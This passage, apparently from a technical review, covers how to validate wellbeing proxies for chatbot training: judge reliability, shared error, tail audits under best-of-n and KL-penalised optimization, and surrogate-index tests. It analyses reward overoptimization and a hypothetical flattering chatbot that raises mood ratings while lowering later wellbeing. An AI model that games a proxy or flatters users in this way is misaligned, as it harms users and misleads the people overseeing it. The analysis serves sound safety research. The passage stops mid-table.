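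Human preference labels can be noisier still. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot replies, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, random choices would match half the time, so 68% corresponds to a reliability of roughly 0.36. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one reply much better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to two similar prompts with similar replies. In PRISM, a widely used preference dataset, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of those pairs. Some of those differences may be deliberate, since the prompts and replies were not identical.

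Averaging several ratings makes a measure much more reliable. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings is kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R), where R is the reliability of one rating. If R is 0.36, averaging four ratings gives 0.69 and averaging fifty gives 0.97. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, found similarly high agreement, 0.966 to 0.975, when it repeatedly split its human data into random halves and estimated the preferences separately in each half. A thumbs-up usually comes from one person judging one reply once, so the reliability of thumbs-up training data is much closer to 0.36.

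### Model judges repeat their mistakes

Researchers measure a model judge's reliability by running it several times on the same items. They often report a chance-corrected figure such as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high. If one label applies to 95% of items, two judges that assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on about 90% of items.

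*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three openly available models three times each. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 for fact-checking summaries, and from 0.27 to 0.56 for choosing between two chatbot conversations. Taking a majority vote over the three runs improved the accuracy of the summary judgements by only one to three percentage points.

Other judges are almost perfectly repeatable but still match human ratings poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 replies three times each. The models gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of replies, yet their scores correlated with average human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340. The nine human raters agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The noise ceiling was therefore close to 1, and correcting for attenuation would barely change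 the judges' correlations, which were low because the judges were measuring something different from what the humans rated.

Those judges had seven or eight billion parameters and were grading a very weak model, so the low correlations may not carry over to better judges. However, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found the same pattern in stronger judges. It tested twelve, including several recent Claude models, on student essays. One or two calls gave a repeatability of at least 0.80, but correlations with human scores stayed between 0.47 and 0.56. Sunkavalli concludes that averaging repeated calls makes a score more precise without removing its bias.

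The main weakness of retest figures for optimization is that they don't reveal errors that repeat on every run. A policy can learn to exploit such errors, whereas random errors partly cancel over a training run. If a judge consistently gives higher scores to certain vocabulary, the retest counts that bias as part of the true value. The judge in Wahi's defect-finding system approved more often once the prompt used particular words, but it could still have had excellent retest reliability.

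Comparing different judges catches more error than checking whether one judge agrees with itself. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself at 0.977, while two different judges agreed with each other at only 0.627. Agreement between raters looks better for mental health ratings. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations for safety, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 (interval 0.71 to 0.82). *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the rubric they used, reports agreement of at least 0.77 between clinicians and model judges. But neither comparison would detect a bias that clinicians and model judges share.

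### Reliability between people and between chatbots

All the figures for wellbeing scales describe differences between people, not the much smaller differences between chatbots. Suppose scores on a wellbeing scale had a standard deviation of 1 across people, and the true effects of different chatbot versions had a standard deviation of 0.05. A trial with 500 people on each version and 500 in a comparison group would estimate those effects with a reliability of only about 0.38.

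Online retail provides a real and more extreme case. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) examined 262 randomized experiments on a consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers in each group. The outcome that mattered was profit up to four weeks after the experiment. Its measured effects had an estimated reliability of 0.104, with an interval that included zero. When true effects are tiny, noise can obscure them even in large samples.

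### When one good day lifts both measures

The ceiling formula assumes that errors in the proxy have nothing to do with errors in the outcome. Someone who rates their mood and fills in a wellbeing survey on the same good day will probably inflate both. Then

observed covariance = true covariance + error covariance,

and the proxy looks better than it is. In the worked example, error makes up 40% of the variance in mood ratings and 20% of the variance in the survey. If those errors correlate at 0.5, they contribute 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.2), or about 0.14, to the observed correlation of 0.35. Only 0.21 is left, and the true correlation comes out at 0.30 instead of 0.51.

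With reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, errors correlated at 0.71 would produce the entire observed correlation of 0.35 even if there were no true relationship. A slightly stronger error correlation could make a relationship that was negative from the start look positive, which independent noise never does.

How much a good day matters is uncertain. Kapteyn and colleagues describe a long dispute about whether passing moods affect answers on life satisfaction, and cite a large study that found no effect of the weather. Collecting the mood rating and the survey on different days is an easy way to keep one good day from raising both, but it doesn't remove longer-lasting influences. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of free time, which makes people watch more of a streaming service now and also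 makes them more likely to keep subscribing.

Randomized trials don't fully avoid the problem. By chance, one group in a trial will contain slightly happier people, and its chatbot will seem to have raised both mood and wellbeing. Across many trials, these chance differences create a correlation between the two estimated effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms, suggests showing this by randomly reshuffling which users belonged to which group. The reshuffling removes any true effect, but strong relationships between metrics will still appear across experiments.

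### Splitting experiments into independent halves

Experiment splitting removes the sampling error that two estimates share when they come from the same users. For each past trial, the developer randomly splits each group of users in half, then estimates the chatbot's effect on mood from one half and its effect on later wellbeing from the other. Different people supply the two estimates, so unusually cheerful users in one half don't skew the estimate from the other. Across trials, the covariance between the two sets of estimates reflects only true effects, apart from random scatter. The developer can swap the halves and average the results. Comparing the same measure across halves also gives its reliability, which the developer can use to correct for attenuation.

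The method needs user-level data from many trials, and each estimate uses data from half as many people. Sigerson and colleagues list alternatives, including larger experiments and subtracting an estimate of the shared error.

### Can shared error help to rank proxies?

Provenzano argues that removing shared error can make it harder to pick the best proxy. In an archive of 262 experiments, Provenzano ranked 69 candidate proxies by how strongly their sampling errors correlated with those of profit and, using split halves, by how well their true effects tracked profit. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.65. Metrics that are correlated across customers have correlated sampling errors, and in this archive they also tended to move together when the platform changed something.

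In simulations built to resemble the archive, the uncorrected method, which leaves the shared error in, ordered two candidates correctly 82% of the time. An estimator that subtracted all of the shared error was right only 64% of the time, even though it was given the exact amount to subtract. A mild correction that adjusted only for the proxy's own noise did best, at 85%. Held-out experiments ranked the methods in broadly the same order, although no single difference from the uncorrected method was statistically significant.

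In a small example from Provenzano, correcting exactly for shared error makes the ranking of two proxies less reliable. Proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the outcome and proxy B has 0.8, so A is better. Shared error adds 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's, which widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.8. Subtracting the shared error returns the gap to 0.2 but doesn't reduce the scatter from having few experiments, so the corrected ranking needs sixteen times as many experiments to be right as often as the uncorrected one.

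Swapping the two error terms shows how much the example depends on the better proxy, A, having more shared error. After the swap, A appears to score 1.4 and B 1.8. The table gives the chance of correctly ranking A first, assuming the measured gap between A and B is normally distributed with a standard error of 0.4.

| Experiments | Shared error | A has more shared error | B has more shared error |
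|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | Kept | 98% | 16% |
| Original number | Removed | 69% | 69% |
| Sixteen times as many | Kept | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| Sixteen times as many | Removed | 98% | 98% |

Keeping the shared error works very well in one case and fails badly in the other, where more data only increases confidence in the wrong answer. Provenzano acknowledges this danger and cites earlier work on clickbait, which raises clicks and lowers purchases even though people who click more tend to buy more.

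Mood ratings for chatbots may well resemble click-bait in this respect. A good day plausibly lifts both mood and survey answers, so the shared error could be large. Yet in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions raised mood and left emotional health unchanged. That is one trial of one trait, but it is a reason not to assume that Provenzano's result carries over. Even in the retail archive, the correlation of 0.65 depended on composite metrics built from the same 14 components. Among those 14 alone, it was 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

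A developer could check this directly by running the split-half comparison on past chatbot trials that all measured later wellbeing. But few randomized trials have been published so far, and they use different scales. Given this limited evidence, removing the shared error is the safer choice, although the resulting ranking will often be too noisy to separate the leading candidates.

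## Can the highest-scoring answers reveal a failure that averages hide?

Correlations and reliabilities describe a proxy over its whole range of scores, but optimization depends mostly on the top of that range. A proxy can therefore do well in a validation study and still incorrectly score the replies that training will favour, because ordinary conversations contain few of them. A tail audit looks for this problem by checking the proxy on the highest-scoring replies.

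### How optimization moves a policy into the tail

In best-of-n selection, the chance that the selected reply comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4% with four draws, 47% with 64 and 63% with 100.

Training can raise scores much further. If a policy's scores are normally distributed, then under the standard training formula the average score rises by √(2 × KL) standard deviations. A KL of 4.5 raises the average by three standard deviations, to a level that the original policy reached about once in 740 replies. A KL of 12.5 raises it by five, to a level reached about once in 3.5 million. A developer who validated the proxy on 1,000 ordinary replies would have seen one or two at the first level and almost certainly none at the second.

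Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the exact relationship for best-of-n. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of replies at score percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. The expected quality of the winner is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1, so best-of-n can start to reduce quality only if Q falls somewhere as u rises. In Gans's example, Q is 0.6 for the bottom 49% of replies, 0.9 for the next 49% and 0.4 for the top 2%. Four draws seldom include a reply from the top 2%, while a hundred usually do. In general, a fault in the top 1% of scores can change the expected quality of best-of-4 by at most 4% of the full quality range.

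### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed error

The damage from the highest-scoring answers depends partly on how large the proxy's errors can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponentially decaying function of x. Unlike normal distributions, which are light-tailed, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so one extreme day can outweigh many ordinary ones.

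Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces a reply with an enormous score. Suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, so that one reply in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces these replies once in a thousand times gains about 1.5 points in average score, with a KL of only 0.013. Targeting even higher, rarer scores achieves the same gain with a smaller KL. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ, gaining 1 point this way would require a KL of about 0.99, and targeting higher scores wouldn't reduce it. When the true value is light-tailed, such a small change to the policy can barely raise it, so nearly all of the gain in score is error.

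This result concerns which policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think actual training would more likely move a policy far from its starting point, and they note that a bounded score prevents this particular failure. A mood rating from 0 to 100 is bounded, though a reward model trained to predict it may not be. Minutes of use are limited only by the length of the day, so they are more likely to reach extreme values.

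The theory's reassuring result needs stronger assumptions. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true value without limit. Very large errors are so rare in this case that a very high total most likely includes a high true value. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high total is more likely to come from a single huge error.

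The weak point is the assumption that error is independent of true value, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. In their counterexample, true value is normally distributed and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad replies. For replies within one standard deviation of the average, the proxy has normally distributed error with twice the spread of the true values. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But only these near-average replies can have large errors, so they get all the highest scores, and strong selection brings true value back to the average.

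To study errors in real reward models, the researchers examined two openly available ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked approximately normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores but found none worth exploiting. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

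These reward models therefore appeared light-tailed, although nobody could search every possible text. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that optimizing against reward models eventually lowers quality. This could not happen if the error were light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happens because the error depends on true value.

Gui and colleagues later worked out what happens when quality has a maximum, an assumption that suits wellbeing better than an unlimited scale. The first three rows of the table assume that error is independent of quality.

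| Type of error | Average quality as the number of draws grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace, with exponential tails | Rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to the level of a random pick |
| Normal, but widest for the worst replies | Can end below a random pick |

The pattern in the third row can take many draws to appear. In simulations, the most heavy-tailed errors produced a decline within 512 draws, but a milder heavy-tailed error still produced steady improvement at that point. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on an overall measure of accuracy, because one simulated proxy with that pattern had a rank accuracy of 0.83 and still failed.

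### When bad answers overtake good ones

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when such a decline sets in. They study maths and programming problems, where a computer can check each answer. Suppose a reward model's scores are normally distributed, with mean μc and standard deviation σc for correct answers, and μw and σw for wrong ones. The highest of n draws lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up when

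μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n).

Solving for n gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)² ÷ (2(σw − σc)²)).

If good answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and bad answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4, the exponent is 1 ÷ 0.32 = 3.125, and bad answers catch up at n = e^3.125 ≈ 23.

Yano and colleagues present n* as only a rough scale for the best number of draws. In this example, if half of all answers are correct, a direct calculation shows that about eight draws is best, with 67% of winning answers correct. That share falls to 65% at 23 draws and 44% at 500, which is worse than choosing at random.

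The formula is also very sensitive to the difference between the two spreads.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | n* |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | About 270,000 |
| 1.3 | 259 |
| 1.4 | 23 |
| 1.5 | 7 |
| 1.6 | 4 |

With a sample of 100 wrong answers, a developer could estimate a standard deviation of 1.4 with a standard error of about 0.1, which is too imprecise to tell whether trouble begins at seven draws or at 259.

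The researchers tested their theory on 2,878 combinations of a problem and an answering model, with 10,000 answers to each. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average score and wrong answers had the wider spread, so the normal model predicts that accuracy will eventually decline as more answers are drawn. But for the four reward models in the appendix, accuracy averaged over all problems kept rising up to 8,192 draws. With one, it rose from 33.5% at 32 draws to 39.5% at 8,192. One possible reason is that a wide spread can come from very low scores, which don't affect which answer is selected. On a set of grade-school maths problems, all six reward models gave wrong answers scores that were skewed towards the low end.

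The formula would be even harder to use for a wellbeing proxy, because replies don't divide neatly into correct and wrong. Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. They also offer a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assumes the curve with the higher average represents the correct answers. That assumption held in 89% of their cases, but it may fail for a mood rating that rewards flattery.

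### Does accuracy at the top predict failure?

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how much each part of a proxy's range matters in training. They assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the proxy misorders replies without changing the overall distribution of scores. Under the standard training formula, a reply with score u counts in proportion to exp(u/λ). At λ = 0.1, where the KL is only 1.3, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half carries less than 1%.

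The team then measured accuracy at the top for rubrics made of weighted criteria that a model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and was also the trusted judge. On 1,000 prompts, the team tested whether each rubric gave a higher score to the reply the judge preferred, using pairs of replies from a strong model and pairs from a weaker one. The initial rubrics did so for 40.3% of the strong pairs and 66.2% of the weak pairs. The 40.3% means that the rubrics often failed to separate two good replies, not that they did worse than a coin toss, because ties counted as errors. Refining the rubrics by comparing excellent replies raised the figure for strong pairs to at most 49.2%.

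The refined rubrics also gave better training results. On health questions, models trained with the initial rubrics beat a comparison model 21.7% of the time, and models trained with the most thoroughly refined rubrics did so 34.4% of the time. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that accuracy at the top is what matters, because accuracy on weak pairs matches the health results equally well. Ranking the five rubric versions by accuracy on strong pairs gives the same order as ranking them by health results, except for one swap between neighbours. Ranking them by accuracy on weak pairs also gives one swap.

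Gui and colleagues ran a larger test on public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks whose answers a computer can check. They paired each task with each of 13 reward models, making 65 cases. For each case they calculated the tail excess, which is the average correctness of the four answers the reward model scored highest minus the average correctness of all 32. A negative value means those four answers are, on average, less likely to be correct than one picked at random.

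Six of the 65 cases had a negative tail excess, and all six were on the programming task. The researchers then used half of the prompts in each case to calculate the tail excess and choose a limit on the number of draws, and tested the limit on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped, which gave 130 tests. The limit clearly helped in nine of them. The table shows how well three measures predicted those nine, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

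| Predictor | Score | 95% interval | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 | Correctness of sampled answers |
| Overall rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 | Correctness of sampled answers |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 | None |

Averages did not hide these failures. The tail excess worked very well, but so did ordinary rank accuracy, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The shape of the scores alone was no use, which is a reason to doubt any audit that doesn't have someone judge the answers. The tail excess does have the practical advantage of showing roughly how much selection is safe. In the six cases where it was negative, limiting the number of draws raised accuracy by about nine percentage points.

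The test covered selection from up to 32 draws but did not include training. It also predicted failures only on new prompts from the same task with the same reward model, which is easier than predicting them for a new proxy.

### How to audit the tail of a wellbeing proxy

Most validation studies contain too few extreme cases to serve as tail audits. Tiwari's study of model judges used 300 replies, of which three would fall in the top 1%. The suicide-risk study in which clinicians rated 90 conversations would have about one.

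For a wellbeing proxy, an audit modelled on the procedure of Gui and colleagues could go as follows.

1. Collect a few hundred realistic prompts, including earlier turns of the conversation, and divide them into two halves.
2. Draw many replies to each prompt from the starting policy and score them with the proxy. A developer who plans to use best-of-64 needs at least 64 replies per prompt.
3. Keep the top scorers for each prompt, along with a random selection of all the replies.
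4. Shuffle the two groups, hide the scores and have independent judges rate how well each reply serves the user.
5. Compare the top scorers' average rating with that of the random selection. Then compare how ratings change with the score inside the top group and overall.
6. If ratings level off or fall near the top, use the first half of the prompts to choose a limit on optimization and the second half to check that it helps.

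Comparing correlations in step 5 would be misleading because any correlation shrinks when you look at a narrow range of scores. If a proxy and the judges' ratings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.35, the correlation within the top eighth of scores is only about 0.16, even though the proxy hasn't failed there. Average ratings and slopes don't have this problem.

By a standard power calculation, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two groups takes about 400 replies in each, and somewhat more if many of them answer the same prompts. A developer has to generate and score 40,000 replies to find 400 in the top 1%, but the judges need to read only 800.

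Some proxies, such as mood ratings, are hard to audit this way. One person can't give a fresh mood rating after each of 64 alternative replies to the same message, so the developer would have to score the replies with a reward model that predicts mood. The audit would then test the reward model and the mood rating together. The judges' errors also need to differ from the proxy's, so human experts are safer than a second model. Experts who read single replies would still miss harm that builds up over months.

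*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because the true goal can't be written down mathematically, which leaves the gap between proxy and goal unknown in the tail. An audit partly avoids this problem, because judges can rate replies without a formula for wellbeing. But their ratings are themselves a proxy, and the audit covers only sampled replies. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can guarantee continued improvement beyond its own size. Training can reach replies that the original policy would produce once in millions of samples, so a clean audit supports a limited amount of optimization but gives little assurance about stronger optimization.

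### The tail of users

A proxy can fail for the users a chatbot affects most strongly without failing among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a more reassuring chatbot raises everyone's mood ratings. It improves later wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations for 95% of users but lowers it by 0.5 for the other 5%, who seek reassurance compulsively. Average wellbeing rises by about 0.02, so mood ratings appear to be a good proxy, even though they rise while wellbeing falls for one user in twenty.

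Replies that harm susceptible users may have ordinary scores. "They're probably just busy" is harmless to most people, and judges who don't know who is asking will rate it that way. An audit of answers would therefore miss the problem unless the prompts included the user's history. Sampling from the untrained policy also can't show whether training would teach a model to treat susceptible users differently.

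Data from Yano and colleagues offer a rough parallel, with problems in place of users. For the reward model whose overall accuracy rose from 33.5% to 39.5%, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the problems where selection backfired. That fall is expected, because the researchers picked out those problems for that reason. But someone who looked only at overall accuracy would not have known that selection had backfired on any problems.

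Typical trials include very few of the users who matter most here. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people for each version of its chatbot, so a group that makes up 5% of the population would contribute about 20 people per version. Comparing groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, nearly twice the harm in the example above. The MIT Media Lab trial divided 981 people among nine conditions, so each condition would include about one person from the most affected 1%.

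Rarer harms may not appear at all. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, there is a 67% chance that nobody in a group of 400 will be harmed. Seeing no such cases among 400 people is compatible with a true rate of about 7 in 1,000, or 70,000 people on a service with ten million users.

Enlarging a general trial is inefficient, because measuring an effect in a group that makes up 5% of the sample as precisely as in the whole sample takes twenty times as many participants. Deliberately recruiting vulnerable people requires far fewer participants, but it exposes them to a chatbot that the researchers suspect might hurt them. Simulated users avoid that risk, but the audit depends on how accurately a model can imitate someone in distress.

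## How can a proxy be tested against later outcomes?

Judges who read a chatbot's replies can only estimate how those replies will affect users over the following months. A more direct check is to follow the users and see how they fare. Medicine and economics have long dealt with the same delay. In a cancer trial, for example, researchers can measure tumours long before they can compare survival. Statisticians have worked out when a treatment's effect on such an early measure, called a surrogate, can be used to infer its effect on the later outcome.

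### Prentice's condition and the surrogate index

Suppose a developer randomly gives some users a new chatbot and the rest the old one. Write W for the chatbot a user gets (1 for new, 0 for old), S for their mood rating after a chat, and Y for their wellbeing six months later. X stands for what the developer knew beforehand, such as the user's age and starting wellbeing. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that S is a valid surrogate if, once we know S, knowing W tells us nothing more about Y. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, use a version that also holds X fixed. For average effects, it requires that

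average Y given (W = 1, S, X) = average Y given (W = 0, S, X).

Among users who started out alike and rated their mood at 7 out of 10, those who had the new chatbot must be doing as well six months later, on average, as those who had the old one. The same must be true at every other mood rating.

If the condition holds, a developer can estimate the effect on later wellbeing without waiting for it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, do this with two sets of data. Past records supply the link between short-term measures and the later outcome:

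m(s, x) = average Y among past users with S = s and X = x.

This prediction is the surrogate index. The developer then calculates it for everyone in the new trial, where Y is still unknown, and compares the two groups:

predicted effect = average m with the new chatbot − average m with the old one.

When the relationships are linear, this means multiplying the effect on each short-term measure by its regression coefficient and adding up the results. In Athey and colleagues' example of a change in class size, the effects on maths and reading scores each count in proportion to how well that score predicts graduation.

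The method also needs random assignment, or something close to it, and past users who are comparable to the new ones, meaning that people with the same mood and background have the same expected later outcome in both datasets. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) simulated an index that had gone out of date. After the true slope between surrogate and outcome had risen from 0.5 to 0.7, the old index's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 31% of the time.

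### Why a correlation among users is not enough

Suppose that among a chatbot's past users, each extra point of mood is associated with 0.2 extra points of later wellbeing. The developer tests a flattering model that raises mood by one point, so the index predicts a wellbeing gain of 0.2 points. But the flattering model also takes up evenings that users would have spent with friends, which lowers their later wellbeing by 0.3 points. Even if the better mood does raise wellbeing by the predicted 0.2 points, the model's true effect is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 points.

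Prentice's condition fails here because, at the same mood rating, users of the flattering model later fare 0.3 points worse than users of the old one. The past data could not have revealed this, since nobody in them had used the flattering model. The developer would have found the same 0.2 even after following ten times as many people, and a stronger correlation between mood and wellbeing would not have prevented this failure.

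Adding the flattering model's users to the data barely helps if the developer pools everyone together. By Chen's formula, the slope falls only from 0.20 to about 0.18 if half of the pooled users had the flattering model and mood has a standard deviation of 2 points within each group. The index still predicts a gain because differences in mood between people outweigh the one-point difference between chatbots.

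The condition can also fail when a chatbot affects wellbeing only through mood. In an example adapted from Chen, U is how well someone's life is going, and W is 1 for users of the new chatbot and 0 for users of the old one. Mood, S, equals W + U, and later wellbeing equals S + U. The new chatbot raises mood by one point, which raises wellbeing by one point. Among users of the old chatbot, however, people whose mood is one point higher also have a U that is one point higher, so their wellbeing is two points higher. The index therefore predicts a gain of 2, twice the true effect. At equal mood, users of the new chatbot have lower wellbeing than users of the old one, because one point of their mood came from the chatbot and not from their lives.

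Bibaut and colleagues describe how differences between users can give the predicted effect on the outcome the wrong sign, a situation known as the surrogate paradox. Suppose a new chatbot raises mood by 1 point for the 80% of users whose lives are stable, and for them each point of mood adds 0.02 points of later wellbeing. It lowers mood by 0.5 points for the other 20%, for whom each point of mood adds 0.4 points. Average mood rises by 0.7 points while average later wellbeing falls by 0.024 points, even though better mood raises later wellbeing for every user.

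Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, write that strong surrogate conditions "almost always fail in practice". Athey and colleagues are more hopeful, because an index can combine many short-term measures and so capture more of the ways a treatment affects the long-term outcome. If the developer in the flattery example also asks about time with friends, they may find that the flattering model reduces it by 1.5 hours a week and that each hour is associated with 0.2 points of wellbeing. The index then predicts a change of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 points, which is correct.

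However, somebody has to think to ask about friends. In a simulation based on advertising data, Chen added a second signal to an index that had missed part of a treatment's effect. When the signal captured none of the missing part, the index underestimated the total effect by 63.5%. When it captured half, the error was 31.5%. The error nearly disappeared only when the signal captured all of it.

### Holding out a version of the chatbot

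If the past data don't record the treatment (W) and the new trial doesn't record the later outcome (Y), no analysis of the two datasets can check Prentice's condition. Checking it requires a randomized trial that runs long enough to measure the later outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested a proxy against later outcomes using GAIN, a job-training programme that randomized people at four sites in California and tracked them for nine years. They set aside the long-term outcomes from Riverside and tried to estimate the programme's long-term effect there. They used people's outcomes from the other three sites but ignored who had received the training. The estimate from an index of the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records was close to the actual long-term effect in Riverside. For average employment, its standard errors were 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine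 years. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have passed such tests, each for a particular kind of programme.

A chatbot developer could run a similar test by holding out a version of the chatbot instead of a site. The developer would randomly assign users to several existing versions, record their mood in the first weeks and survey their wellbeing some months later. They would then estimate the relationship between mood and wellbeing from all the versions but one, use it to predict the remaining version's effect on wellbeing from its effect on mood, and compare the prediction with the survey results. They could make full use of the data by repeating this with each version held out in turn. The test is still useful if the company has retired some of the versions by the time the surveys come in, because it evaluates the proxy rather than the chatbots.

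The developer can fit the link in two ways. Fitting it across individual users gives the ordinary surrogate index, with the problems described above. Fitting it across versions, so that each version's effect on mood predicts its effect on wellbeing, avoids some of them. Random assignment has nothing to do with how a user's life was already going, so people who are cheerful for other reasons no longer distort the slope. (Chance differences between small groups still can, unless the developer splits the users into independent halves.)

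The table shows an invented case with four versions, each compared with a neutral one. The prediction for each version is its effect on mood multiplied by a slope fitted to the other three.

| Version | Effect on mood | Predicted effect on wellbeing | Actual effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More humour | +0.3 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Clearer explanations | +0.5 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Follows up on users' plans | +1.0 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
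| Flattery | +1.0 | +0.20 | −0.10 |

The first three versions gain exactly 0.2 points of wellbeing for each point of mood, so a slope fitted to them wrongly predicts that flattery will improve wellbeing. Once the fit includes flattery, the predictions for the other three are poor as well. Flattery and following up on plans raise mood equally but have opposite effects on wellbeing, so no rule based on mood alone can predict both effects correctly.

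### What the test would cost

Real effects are probably much smaller than these. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots left room for an effect on emotional health of at most about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group to detect a difference of d standard deviations with 80% power is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d².

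With d = 0.05, this comes to about 6,300 people per version, roughly three times as many as in Kirk and colleagues' entire trial. The four versions in the table and the neutral one would together need about 31,000 people. If only 37% of participants answered the final survey, as in the year-long study of Character.AI users, the developer would have to recruit about 85,000.

Adjusting for starting wellbeing considerably reduces the number of people needed. If starting wellbeing correlates with later wellbeing at 0.75, the adjustment removes about 56% of the variance, and 2,700 people per version are enough. But detecting that a prediction is wrong by 0.025 standard deviations takes four times as many people as detecting an effect of 0.05, even if the prediction itself has no statistical error.

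Four or five versions would also give only a very rough estimate of the slope. Bibaut and colleagues simulated between 45 and 2,000 experimental groups, with only 100 people in each. Their method doesn't need every group to show a clear effect, so a developer with a fixed budget might do better to test many versions on fewer people each. A company with millions of users could easily find participants, but getting them to answer a survey months later would be harder.

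### Violations that usually go undetected

A developer could save money by recording everyone's mood as a short-term surrogate but surveying only some people later about the outcome. Chen compared seven estimators for this situation on eleven kinds of simulated data, with up to 2,000 repetitions of each set-up. Some simulations satisfied Prentice's condition. In others, part of the treatment's effect bypassed the surrogate, the surrogate worked differently for different groups of users, or the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome drifted over time.

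The table compares the estimators when 2,000 of 10,000 people have a known outcome. The third column shows how many times smaller each estimator's typical error is than the error from using those 2,000 outcomes alone. These errors come from a simulation where Prentice's condition holds. The last column shows how often a 95% interval contains the true effect when a fifth of that effect bypasses the surrogate.

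| Estimator | Use of the short-term measure | Gain in precision if the condition holds | Coverage if a fifth bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | None | 1.0 | 96% |
| Naive surrogate | Effect on the surrogate times a simple slope | 2.6 | 82% |
| Surrogate index | Predicted outcome for everyone | 2.9 | 68% |
| Composite proxy | Weights learned from past experiments | 3.2 | 66% |
| PPI++ | Predictions, corrected with the known outcomes | 1.4 | 96% |
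| AIPW | A similar correction that also models whose outcomes are known | 1.4 | 96% |
| Hybrid | A blend of the surrogate index and PPI++ | 2.0–2.2 | 93% |

PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts with the effect among people whose outcomes are known. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the predicted effect in the whole trial and the predicted effect among those people. If the developer picks the surveyed people at random, this difference averages out to zero, so bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The surrogate index has no such correction. When 40% of the effect bypassed the surrogate, the index's intervals contained the true effect only 2% of the time.

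Chen worked out a formal test of whether the surrogate index and PPI++ estimates differ by more than chance. It would be reasonable to use the index only when the two agree, but the test often misses violations that matter. Chen looked for the range in which the index's intervals contain the truth less than 90% of the time and the test detects a difference in fewer than half of trials.

| People in the trial | Share of the effect that bypasses the surrogate |
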